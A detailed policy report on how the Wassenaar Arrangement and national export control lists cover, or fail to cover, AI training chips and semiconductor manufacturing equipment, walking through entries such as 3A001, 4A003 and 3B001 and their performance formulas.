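# AI Training Chips and Chipmaking Equipment on Export Control Lists: What Is Missing and How It Could Be Added

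## What is an export control list, and where does the gap lie?

An export control list is a catalogue of goods, software and technology that need a government permit, or licence, before they leave a country. Besides weapons, such lists cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The main international list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states formed in 1996. Its members agree on the list by consensus, and each then enacts it in its own law. The list has no entry written specifically for the chips that train AI models, and it covers only some of the machines that make chips. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and some other states now have their own entries.

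No export control list covered the most common AI chips until October 2022, and Wassenaar's list and the national lists that copy it without additions still do not. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed the US list when it generally matched Wassenaar's. Khan found that it covered field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, but not graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips used for AI training. Khan could not give a clear answer on custom-built AI chips, because the list had an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits" but officials probably did not read it as covering them. The US list changed with the first rule on advanced computing chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Department of Commerce that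 runs dual-use controls. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates that rule to 7 October 2022.

Wassenaar still revises its controls on other items. At the December 2025 meeting in Vienna, its members changed entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) contains nothing on AI chips or chipmaking tools.

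### The chips and the tools

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits its training data, and most of that work is matrix multiplication. An AI training chip is a processor that does many of these multiplications at once, usually on numbers of only 16 or 8 bits, because training tolerates rough arithmetic. The best-known kind is the GPU, which was originally designed for graphics. Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and the application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) that several firms design for training. CSET's *A Growing Yard* names all of these among the chips that the US rule targets, and notes that the Bureau did not list general-purpose processors (CPUs) as targets.

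Chipmakers build such processors in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. A lithography machine then uses a mask to project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool cuts away the film wherever the pattern has left it bare. Ion implanters shoot atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Inspection and metrology tools check for defects and measure the result before the next layer goes on. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be. The two most advanced kinds of lithography machine are EUV, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and immersion DUV, which passes deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through water.

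A factory needs all these steps, and the lists have never covered them evenly. In 2020 Khan found EUV machines, some deposition tools and some ion implanters on the US list, but no etching tools and no process control (inspection and metrology) tools.

Governments use AI training chips and chipmaking equipment as a point of control over AI because few firms can make them and because, unlike a trained model, they have to be physically shipped across borders. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the official US view that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help China and other countries under a US arms embargo with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction.

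### What an entry does, and what happens without one

A list entry is a numbered paragraph that defines an item by technical parameters, such as a speed, a wavelength or a temperature. The exporter checks the product against these parameters and, if it meets them, must apply for a licence, which officials then grant or refuse. Listing an item is far from banning its export. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the trade body of US chipmakers, told the US government that allied systems at the time refused only a small fraction of dual-use applications, including those for China.

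A product that falls even just short of the parameters can usually be exported without a licence. Exceptions include sales to embargoed destinations and to listed buyers. The United States keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence even for goods on no control list. In 2018 the Bureau added the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua, which had just built a $6 billion plant. Staff of the American toolmaker Applied Materials left the site that day, and engineers from other suppliers, including ASML, soon followed. Khan suggests that ASML may have gone along because its lithography machines had little value there without American deposition, etching and process control tools. The plant stopped work in 2019. The EU has no such list and must use sanctions law to target particular companies, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor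 Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The remaining exception is the catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. In the EU, Article 4 of the dual-use regulation applies when an exporter knows, or is told by the authorities, that an item is meant for weapons of mass destruction or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. China has been under an EU arms embargo since 1989, though the Semiconductor Industry Association found it unclear whether that embargo covers all military items or only lethal weapons.

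The American version depends on "knowledge", which the rules define broadly. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that an exporter has knowledge of a forbidden use if there is a high probability of it, and that deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. Anyone who notices a "red flag", an abnormal circumstance in the deal, must resolve the suspicion before shipping. The Bureau can also tell a company that a transaction could involve a forbidden use, and the company then needs a licence for goods that would otherwise need none. In October 2022 the Bureau added a catch-all for items used to make advanced chips in China. CSIS found that allied catch-alls cover only weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with the possible exception of the EU's.

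Setting aside US rules that apply abroad, a dealer in Europe selling a thousand unlisted AI chips to a Chinese cloud company in 2024 would have needed a licence only if it knew of a weapons or military use, or if officials had told it of one. The customer would probably not have disclosed such a use, and the same chips can run a shopping site or support weapons research. To stop the sale, officials would have needed intelligence about the buyer before the chips shipped. A control list entry requires the dealer to apply for a licence for every sale above the threshold, so the licensing office can ask questions before the sale goes ahead.

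That is the main reason officials prefer an entry. Customs checks are another reason, because an officer at an airport can compare a model number with a threshold but cannot inspect a buyer's intentions. Exporters prefer entries because they can sort a whole catalogue once, by part number, instead of guessing each customer's plans and bearing the legal risk of a wrong guess. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* reports the European Commission's argument that common EU entries are more effective and transparent than separate national ones, and put firms in different member states on an equal footing.

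Designers can avoid control under a list entry by keeping a product just below the entry's published threshold. After October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers chips that fell slightly below the American threshold. A catch-all has no such threshold, which is why countries with long lists still keep one.

### Reading an entry number

The EU's entry for AI training chips is 3A501.a.16. Each part of the number carries information.

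| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Category 3, electronics. Computers are in category 4, sensors and lasers in category 6. |
| A | Systems, equipment and components. The other letters are B for test, inspection and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means technical know-how. |
| 5 | The origin of the control. A 0 in this place marks an item that Wassenaar has adopted; a 5 marks one that it has not adopted as a whole. |
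| 01 | The serial number, which pairs the entry with 3A001, the Wassenaar entry for electronic components. |
| a | General purpose integrated circuits. |
| 16 | The item within that group. |

3A501.a contains only two items, which are numbered 15 and 16 because the neighbouring Wassenaar group, 3A001.a, ends at 14. Chips belong in section 3A and the tools that make them in 3B, so the gap spans both sections. Much of the world uses this system. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department uses the same heading for its own section 3A, and the US list uses the same categories and letters.

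Behind the number stands one line of law. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with one or more digital processing units and a "Total Processing Performance" (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The Commission defines the measure as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical peak. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic move in matrix multiplication. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The exporter adds up the result for all processing units on the chip. If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

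A chip with a datasheet figure of 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits therefore scores 750 × 8 = 6,000 and needs a licence. At 16 bits, a chip reaches the same score at 375 trillion. The Commission's worked example in the 2025 text uses 300 trillion at 16 bits, which gives only 4,800. That is the threshold in the US rule, so the example is probably left over from American wording. The error is small, but exporters work from such notes. The entry is otherwise easy to apply, because the exporter calculates the score from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A separate entry, 4A507, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips, so putting the chip in a server does not exempt it.

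### From Wassenaar to national law

Wassenaar's list has no legal force of its own. The members meet once a year and adopt changes by consensus, so a single state, Russia included, can block an addition. CSIS estimates that adding an item takes up to three years even in favourable conditions. Each government must then write the change into its own rules before it applies to exporters in that country.

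Putting the regimes' decisions into law adds to the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put decisions from the December 2022 Wassenaar meeting into the US list in October 2023. The EU's common list is Annex I of the dual-use regulation, which the Commission usually replaces once a year by a delegated regulation. The Commission adopted its text for the regimes' 2024 changes on 8 September 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object. The new list was published on 14 November and applied from the next day, according to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The next annual update, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, appeared on 19 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software company AEB.

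Britain has kept its own list since leaving the EU. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025) uses letters in the margin to show where entries come from, such as WS for Wassenaar's list of sensitive items. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are important chip economies outside Wassenaar, but all three keep semiconductor controls close to Wassenaar's. Taiwan cannot join because of its legal status.

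A state can also add entries without any regime decision. Article 9 of the EU regulation lets a member state list further items for reasons of public security or human rights. Under Article 10, other member states may require licences for items on that national list. The Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports the July 2026 edition. Malaysia, which is outside Wassenaar, gave AI chips their own code, 3U090, in a 2025 directive that MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No 1* explains to exporters. The EU's "500" entries of November 2025 were its first for emerging technologies without the regimes' agreement, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, and Britain introduced similar entries a month later. According to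 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a growing number of states have adopted controls on items that Wassenaar's members had already proposed and discussed, because of the Russian veto.

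## Why does the Wassenaar list miss AI training chips?

An AI training chip could fall under category 3 (electronics) or category 4 (computers) of the Wassenaar list. The electronics entries cover chips based on their material, resistance to heat and radiation, or special function, and an ordinary silicon GPU has none of the listed features. The main computer entry is based on speed, but it counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which AI training hardly uses. The list therefore covers some AI servers but misses newer ones that are better at AI.

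### The electronics entry

General-purpose chips belong in 3A001.a (3.A.1.a in Wassenaar's own documents). Most of its items describe parts needed in missiles, satellites and radars but not in ordinary computers.

| Items | Chips covered | Why an AI training chip falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chips hardened against radiation | Data centres do not need hardened chips |
| 2 | Processors, memories and some other kinds that can work above 125 °C, below −55 °C, or across that whole range | Its maker rates it for a cooled server room |
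| 3, 11 | Processors and other digital chips that use compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide | It uses silicon |
| 5, 13, 14 | Chips that convert between analogue and digital signals or synthesise waveforms | It works on data already in digital form |
| 6 | Optical chips for signal processing | It computes electrically |
| 7 | Large field-programmable chips | The buyer cannot reconfigure its circuits |
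| 9 | "Neural network integrated circuits" | Officials have probably read the item narrowly |
| 10 | Custom chips whose maker does not know their function or what equipment they will go into | Its maker knows both |
| 12 | Processors for fast Fourier transforms | It is a general processor |

GPUs are fast enough to meet the speed thresholds in items 7 and 12, but each item covers only a specific kind of chip, and GPUs are neither kind. Item 7 applies to field-programmable chips with more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or with serial links that carry at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. The H100, Nvidia's main AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, sends about 3,600 gigabits per second to neighbouring GPUs. Item 12 covers processors for the fast Fourier transform, the standard calculation for finding the frequencies in a radar or sonar signal. Its limit for a signal of 1,024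 points is half a millisecond, and a modern GPU needs only microseconds.

Item 10 could occasionally apply to AI chips. It covers custom chips whose function or use the manufacturer does not know. Its criteria include having more than 1,500 terminals, which large AI chips do. Nvidia knows what its products do, so the item does not cover them. A contract manufacturer that builds a custom chip from a client's drawings may know less, and might then need a licence to ship it. The client can remove that need by explaining what the chip is for.

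Item 9 comes closest to covering AI chips. It lists neural network integrated circuits without a speed threshold or a definition, and in plain English a chip built to run neural networks is one. But officials have probably read the item narrowly, as Khan judged, and the phrase suits an older kind of chip that Intel and others made around 1990, with artificial neurons wired into the circuit. A government could in principle adopt a wider reading without a Wassenaar vote. That reading would be easier to justify for a chip that only runs neural networks than for a GPU, which also draws graphics and simulates weather.

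### Neural computers and systolic arrays

Category 4 has two entries that look relevant but, as defined, are not. The European Commission's list of November 2025 reproduces them, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) dates the underlying Wassenaar text to 5 December 2024.

Entry 4A001 repeats the heat, cold and radiation tests for whole computers, and AI servers don't meet them. The entry covers machines built to run below −45 °C or above 85 °C, and machines hardened to withstand, for example, a total radiation dose of more than 5,000 gray, roughly a thousand times what would kill a person.

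Entry 4A004 covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers", whatever their speed. Engineers also call the core of Google's TPU a systolic array. It is a grid of small multipliers through which data moves in step, each cell passing its result to the next. But the entry defines a systolic array computer as one whose user can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates, the basic building blocks of a digital circuit. A TPU's designers fix the grid before manufacture, and the user controls only what goes into it.

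The same entry covers "neural computers", which mimic neurons and have hardware that can change the strength and number of the connections between its components based on earlier data. Training an AI model also changes connection strengths, but on a GPU these are numbers in memory, which software updates without changing the wiring. Experimental "neuromorphic" chips, such as Intel's Loihi, fit the definition better, but companies do not use them to train large models. 4A004 also covers "optical computers", which represent data as light and compute with directly coupled optical devices. AI servers send light through the cables between them, but they calculate with transistors.

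### How Adjusted Peak Performance works

The remaining candidate is 4A003, the entry for fast digital computers. Its paragraph b covers those with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent.

The European Commission's text sets out the calculation. For each processor, the exporter finds FPO, the peak number of additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more that it can complete in one clock cycle. Dividing by t, the length of a cycle, gives the processor's rate:

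R = FPO / t

The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight W and adds up the results for all n processors in the computer:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The H100 can complete 33,792 such operations per cycle when it uses its matrix units, and it runs at up to 1.98 billion cycles per second. Its rate is therefore about 67 trillion operations per second, or 67 teraflops, which matches Nvidia's datasheet. As with TPP, the calculation uses the theoretical maximum, and the exporter must assume that parts of the chip work simultaneously if the manufacturer claims that they can.

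The weight is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for any other processor. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers, as Cray supercomputers did in the 1970s and 1980s. GPUs do something similar, but the definition requires, among other things, at least eight registers that each hold at least 64 numbers of 64 bits. Nvidia's GPUs handle data in groups of 32, so the lower weight appears to apply. AMD's data-centre GPUs work in groups of 64, so their status is less clear.

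The text sets the rate at zero for a processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Google's TPUs have no hardware for such arithmetic, so they add nothing to a machine's APP, however many it contains.

The formula also limits which processors the exporter adds together. They must operate at the same time and share memory, meaning that a processor can reach any memory location in the system through hardware alone. Exporters do not add up machines that communicate over a local network, through input/output controllers or through connections that depend on software. If a company trains a model on 50,000 chips in servers connected by an ordinary network, APP is therefore calculated for each server and not for the data centre as a whole.

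### Three generations of AI server

AI companies usually buy Nvidia's training chips in servers of eight. Nvidia's NVLink connections let each chip read and write the others' memory directly, which appears to satisfy the rule on shared memory. The table applies the formula to three generations of chip, using rounded figures from Nvidia's datasheets. Speeds are per chip, in trillions of operations per second, and exclude the doubling Nvidia advertises for matrices containing many zeros.

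| Chip | 64-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | APP of eight chips | Above 70 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 2,000 | not supported | 8 × 67 × 0.3 = 161 WT | Yes |
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 8 × 37 × 0.3 = 89 WT | Yes |
| B300 | 1.25 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 8 × 1.25 × 0.3 = 3 WT | No |

The ranking by APP is almost the reverse of the ranking by usefulness for AI. The B300 matches the B200 at 8 bits, is 50% faster at 4 bits and has about 50% more memory, yet a B300 server scores 3 WT and a B200 server scores 89. Nvidia gave up most of the B300's 64-bit arithmetic to make room for more 4-bit arithmetic. Counting the server's central processors would add only a few WT to each score.

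The result does not depend on how officials settle the doubtful points. If they applied the vector weight of 0.9, the B300 server would reach 9 WT, still far below the limit. If they counted only the H100's standard 64-bit units, at 34 teraflops, instead of its matrix units, the H100 server would score 82 WT, still above the limit. The B200 server is closer to the limit, and with six chips instead of eight it would score 67 WT and fall outside the entry.

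Some AI servers are therefore on the Wassenaar list as computers, although the chips inside them are not listed as chips. In 2024 a European dealer needed a licence for a complete server with eight H100s but, catch-all controls aside, not for the bare processors. Whether a server is listed also depends on how its chips are connected. Nvidia sells the H100 as a plug-in card too. Eight cards that communicate only through the server's ordinary input/output slots are probably not counted together, and a single card scores less than 20 WT.

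A module, the stage between the bare chip and the server, is a small board that carries one GPU and plugs into a larger board for eight. Paragraph c of 4A003 covers electronic assemblies specially designed to combine processors so that their total exceeds the limit in paragraph b. This arguably includes an H100 or B200 module, even when it is shipped alone. It probably does not include a B300 module, because an exception covers assemblies for products whose largest configuration stays below the limit. Nvidia's largest B300 system links 72 of the chips in one rack, and the GPUs together total only 27 WT. The rack's central processors share memory with the GPUs and would add considerably more, so an exporter would have to calculate the total for both. The heading of 4A003 also includes "specially designed components" of listed computers, but that phrase is hard to apply to a chip that works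 equally well in smaller, unlisted machines.

Paragraph 4A003.g covers networking equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. That limit is low by current standards, since a single fast network port in an AI data centre carries 50 gigabytes per second. But the paragraph excludes internal connections, passive equipment such as plain cables, and the controllers that connect a computer to a network, which together make up much of what an AI cluster needs.

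According to the European Commission's text, entries 4D001 and 4E001 cover software and technology for developing or producing computers above 24 WT, a lower limit than the one for the computers themselves. The drawings for a four-chip B200 server, which reaches 44 WT, would therefore need a licence, although the server itself would not. The design of an eight-chip B300 server would not be covered unless its central processors brought the total above 24 WT.

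Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. To catch the B300 server based on its GPUs, members would have to lower the limit from 70 WT to about 3 WT. A current server with two high-end central processors and no GPU can reach that level, so the change would require licences to export machines that host websites and company databases, and it would still miss the TPU.

### How 64-bit arithmetic became the yardstick

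Wassenaar took over its computer controls from CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted trade with the Soviet bloc. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes the main task of today's regimes as listing weapons and goods with some clear relationship to making or using them. Computers were linked to weapons through simulation. Nuclear warhead designers calculate how a shock wave compresses metal, and missile and aircraft designers calculate how air flows around a body. Such work was a real concern in the 1990s. In 1996, for example, the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

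These simulations need precise numbers. A program divides space into millions of cells and updates them over many thousands of small time steps, each starting from the rounded results of the last. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, so the rounding errors usually stay small. The common 16-bit format has about three, and the errors could make the result useless. Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error because each step corrects the model slightly using a random sample of the data, and the noise from sampling is usually larger than the rounding error.

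The computer entry did not always ignore low precision. Before APP, the lists used "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. CTP counted operations at every word length and discounted the shorter ones by a factor L:

L = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 16-bit one as half, and an 8-bit one as five twelfths. On that scale, a single B300 would rank above the H100 and score on the order of a billion MTOPS, thousands of times the American limit of 190,000 in the early 2000s. Members would certainly have raised the limit many times by now, but this kind of measure would have kept AI machines near the top of the range.

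Members agreed to replace CTP with APP in December 2005, and governments adopted the change in their own lists in 2006. CTP was laborious to calculate, and ordinary processors had begun to reach scores once typical of supercomputers. APP was simpler and came closer to measuring what weapons designers needed. The heavier weight for vector processors served the same purpose, because vector machines tended to get closer to their theoretical peak on scientific problems. The choice was reasonable at the time, since researchers did not begin to train neural networks on GPUs in large numbers until after 2012, and they did much of that early work at 32 bits.

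The limit has since risen almost a hundredfold, from 0.75 WT in 2006 to 8 in 2014, 12.5 in 2015, 16 in 2016, 29 in 2017 and 70 by the December 2024 list. Members had to keep raising it because each new generation of ordinary servers would otherwise have needed licences. The rise from 29 to 70 WT also put servers with eight Nvidia A100s, an important AI chip and the predecessor of the H100, well below the limit. Each A100 has a 64-bit speed of 19.5 teraflops, so a server with eight of them scores 47 WT, well above the 2017 limit.

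APP may also be losing its value for its original purpose. Programmers can use the Ozaki scheme to reconstruct a 64-bit multiplication from many low-precision ones, and Nvidia has built a version into its mathematics library. A chip with little 64-bit hardware can then do some of the work that the entry was meant to restrict. The formula counts a processor's 64-bit performance, but it has no explicit rule for 64-bit results that software assembles from lower-precision operations.

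### The lists of December 2025 and 2026

The members published a new list on 5 December 2025, after their meeting in Vienna (University of Liège, *Chaudfontaine Newsletter Issue 61*, 2025). The chair's statement mentioned no changes to the controls on computers, so the limit is probably still 70 WT.

Later national updates are good evidence that this list contains no new entry for AI chips. In October 2026, *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026), from the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, announced changes to the UK list under two separate headings. One covered changes that the regimes, including Wassenaar, had agreed in their 2025 reviews. The other covered changes to controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, which the department attributed to Britain's "wider international commitments".

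The EU also appears to have kept its new chip controls separate from those agreed by all Wassenaar members. Its 2026 update follows the regimes' 2025 decisions and adds commitments that member states accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). AEB reports that the additional integrated circuits went into 3A501, whereas a chip entry agreed by all the members would have gone into 3A001. This numbering suggests that Wassenaar itself had not adopted the new chip controls, although the description of the commitments could imply that it had.

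Wassenaar's members usually hold their annual meeting in early December. As of 5 December 2026, the results of that year's meeting did not appear to be public.

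## Which chipmaking tools does the Wassenaar list miss, and why?

The Wassenaar entry for chipmaking equipment, 3B001, covers EUV lithography machines, reactors for growing certain crystal layers, a few specialised ion implanters and some masks. It misses immersion DUV machines, which Chinese factories use to make 7 nm chips, and most tools for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. Wassenaar members removed one type of deposition tool from the list in 2011, lithography machines using 193 nm light in 2014, and plasma etching tools in 2015.

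### Entry 3B001, paragraph by paragraph

The table again uses the European Commission's list of November 2025, which reproduces the Wassenaar text. The last column names related products that an AI chip factory needs but the paragraph does not cover.

| Paragraph | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| a | Reactors for epitaxy, mainly of materials other than silicon | Silicon epitaxy |
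| b | Ion implanters for hydrogen, helium and oxygen, for silicon implants into a hot wafer, or with direct writing | Ordinary implanters for boron, phosphorus and arsenic |
| c, d | "Not used" | Etching tools and most deposition tools |
| e | Vacuum systems that move wafers between listed tools | Systems that connect unlisted tools |
| f | EUV machines, mask writers and some specialised lithography tools | Immersion DUV machines |
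| g, i | Masks and imprint templates for chips in 3A001 | Masks and templates for AI training chips |
| h | Phase-shift masks for light below 245 nm | Phase-shift masks for most memory chips |
| j | Blank plates for EUV masks | Finished EUV masks for AI training chips |

Epitaxy means growing a layer that continues the crystal structure of the wafer beneath it. Paragraph a covers reactors that do this with any material other than silicon, if the layer's thickness varies by less than ±2.5% across 75 mm. It also covers two kinds of reactor used for compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide. Armed forces need these compounds for high-frequency radar and communications, whereas AI chips are mostly silicon. The paragraph also lists atomic layer epitaxy, an older relative of atomic layer deposition (ALD). ALD builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, but most ALD films in a modern chip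 do not continue the crystal below them, so the paragraph probably does not cover ordinary ALD tools.

Paragraph b has a similar bias. Chipmakers mainly implant boron, phosphorus or arsenic, and the paragraph mentions none of them. Its thresholds for hydrogen and helium are a beam energy of 20 kiloelectronvolts and a current of 10 milliamperes. Wafer makers use hydrogen and helium beams like these, as well as strong oxygen beams, to make wafers with an insulating layer under the surface. These wafers suit chips that must withstand radiation.

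Paragraph e covers wafer handling systems that keep wafers in a vacuum between processes, but only if they are designed to connect more than two different kinds of tool from paragraphs a and b. Etching tools and one type of deposition tool once counted towards that number, so deleting them from the list also narrowed paragraph e. A system that links etching, cleaning and ordinary deposition chambers now needs no licence under 3B001.

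The gap in the chip entry also creates a gap in the equipment entry's coverage of masks. Paragraph g covers only masks for chips listed in 3A001, and AI training chips are not among them. Paragraph h probably catches many of the masks used with 193 nm light for AI processors, because such masks often shift the phase of the light to sharpen the image. But it exempts masks for unlisted memory chips, which would include the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor. Under paragraph j, a blank mask plate for EUV needs a licence, even though the finished mask for an AI chip may not.

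Entry 3B001 has no paragraph for inspection, metrology, cleaning, annealing or polishing tools. The entry for test equipment, 3B002, covers only testers for certain microwave components. Khan found in 2020 that the controls also omitted tools for assembling chips and making wafers. Assembly has since become more important for AI because manufacturers have to join processors and memory closely in one package. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts processors, memory and this packaging as the three bottlenecks in China's production of AI chips.

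### The lithography formula

Paragraph f.1 covers the machines that project a mask's pattern onto a wafer, if they pass either of two tests. The light source must have a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or the machine must have a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) of 45 nm or less. EUV machines pass the first test easily. Immersion DUV machines, at exactly 193 nm, fail it, so their status depends on the second test:

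MRF = K × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. It stays below 1 in a machine with air between lens and wafer, and water raises it to 1.35 in the best immersion machines. The Wassenaar list sets K at 0.35, which gives

MRF = 0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50 nm

The machine misses the limit by 5 nm. With K at 0.25, the value in the EU's separate entry 3B501, the same machine gets a different result:

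MRF = 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 36 nm

K stands for everything in the process, other than the wavelength and the lens, that affects how fine a pattern the factory can print. This includes the mask design, the angle of the light and the light-sensitive coating. ASML calls it k1 and puts its physical limit at 0.25.

That limit follows from the way a lens forms an image. A mask with evenly spaced parallel lines splits the light into separate beams, and the closer the lines, the wider the angle between the beams. The lens must catch at least two neighbouring beams, because a single beam produces only even brightness. In the most extreme case the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens. The distance from one line to the next, called the pitch, is then as small as it can be:

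smallest pitch = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

A line and the gap beside it each take up half the pitch, so the narrowest line is 0.25 × wavelength / numerical aperture. Current immersion machines print lines of about 38 nm in a single exposure, which corresponds to a K of about 0.27. Wassenaar's K of 0.35 therefore describes an easier process, with lines considerably wider than the narrowest these machines can print.

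| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | MRF at K = 0.35 | MRF at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 9 nm | 6 nm |

Better lenses could not have brought immersion machines under the Wassenaar limit. At K = 0.35, a machine would need a numerical aperture of 1.50 to reach 45 nm, but the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid under the lens, which is about 1.44 for water at this wavelength. At K = 0.25, the machine needs an aperture of only 1.07, which the best immersion machines exceed and dry machines cannot reach. The choice of K therefore determines whether a 45 nm limit covers only EUV machines or immersion machines as well.

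### How 193 nm machines left the list

Until December 2014, the first test covered any wavelength shorter than 245 nm, so the list included all 193 nm machines, dry or immersion, and the formula hardly mattered for them. At their meeting that month, the members lowered the wavelength limit to 193 nm and the MRF limit from 95 to 45 nm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) attributes the change to progress in lithography and in the feature sizes of chips with military significance.

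That explanation fits dry machines better than immersion machines. In 2014 leading chipmakers were making their most advanced chips with immersion DUV, and they did not use EUV in volume until about four years later. The members had in effect removed the best lithography machine then in mass production from the list. Foreign competition did not require this, since both makers of immersion machines, ASML and Nikon, were in member states. The Bureau's explanation does not mention immersion, and it is unclear whether the members intended to remove immersion machines. If they had lowered K to match factory practice when they lowered the limit, those machines would have stayed on the list.

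### Why multiple patterning defeats the formula

MRF describes the finest repeated pattern a machine can print in one exposure. A factory can print finer patterns by building up one layer of the chip in several rounds, a technique called multiple patterning.

The simplest version splits a dense set of lines between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are twice as close together. The two exposures must line up within a few nanometres, so some national entries also set a limit for this alignment, known as overlay.

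Another version needs only one exposure for the dense lines. The factory prints a set of lines and deposits a thin film over them. It then etches the film from the flat surfaces, leaving it only on the two sides of each line, and removes the original lines. The two narrow walls left from each line serve as the pattern for the next etch. One round reduces a 76 nm pitch to 38 nm, and a second reduces it to 19 nm. Further masks then cut the lines to length.

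These numbers are small enough for modern AI chips. A label such as "7 nm" names a generation of technology, not a measurement on the chip. The densest patterns on a 7 nm chip repeat roughly every 30 to 40 nm. The American Enterprise Institute reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without any EUV machines.

Making advanced chips without EUV takes considerably more machine time and money. The Institute says a modern 7 nm processor goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV must repeat the exposure two to four times for a dozen or so of the most critical layers. It estimates that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion machines per wafer as they would if they had the best EUV machines. At 5 nm, it estimates that SMIC's costs are 40–50% higher than those of the Taiwanese chipmaker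 TSMC, and that as few as 20% of SMIC's chips work. A commercial factory would probably avoid such a process, but a state that wants its own supply of AI chips may accept it.

A chipmaker using multiple patterning also benefits from several gaps in 3B001 at once. The technique replaces a better lithography machine with more rounds of deposition and etching, and the factory must measure the result after each round. Of these tools, Wassenaar covered only EUV machines after 2015. Adding the best deposition, etching and metrology tools would have made this route harder, even without immersion machines on the list.

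### The deposition paragraph, deleted in 2011

Paragraph 3B001.d covered tools for plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition (PECVD), which use an electrically charged gas to lay down films, often insulating ones, at moderate temperatures. Members deleted the paragraph at their December 2011 meeting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) records their reasons. The tools were widely available and used overwhelmingly for civilian consumer products. Members also saw no basis for controlling this type of deposition tool when they had never controlled any other.

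The argument from consistency was weak. Some reactors that members kept on the list, in paragraph a, also deposit films from a vapour, although those films are crystalline. Members could also have removed the inconsistency by adding more types of tool. The United States later did this in its own list, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) put a range of advanced deposition tools into the empty paragraph d.

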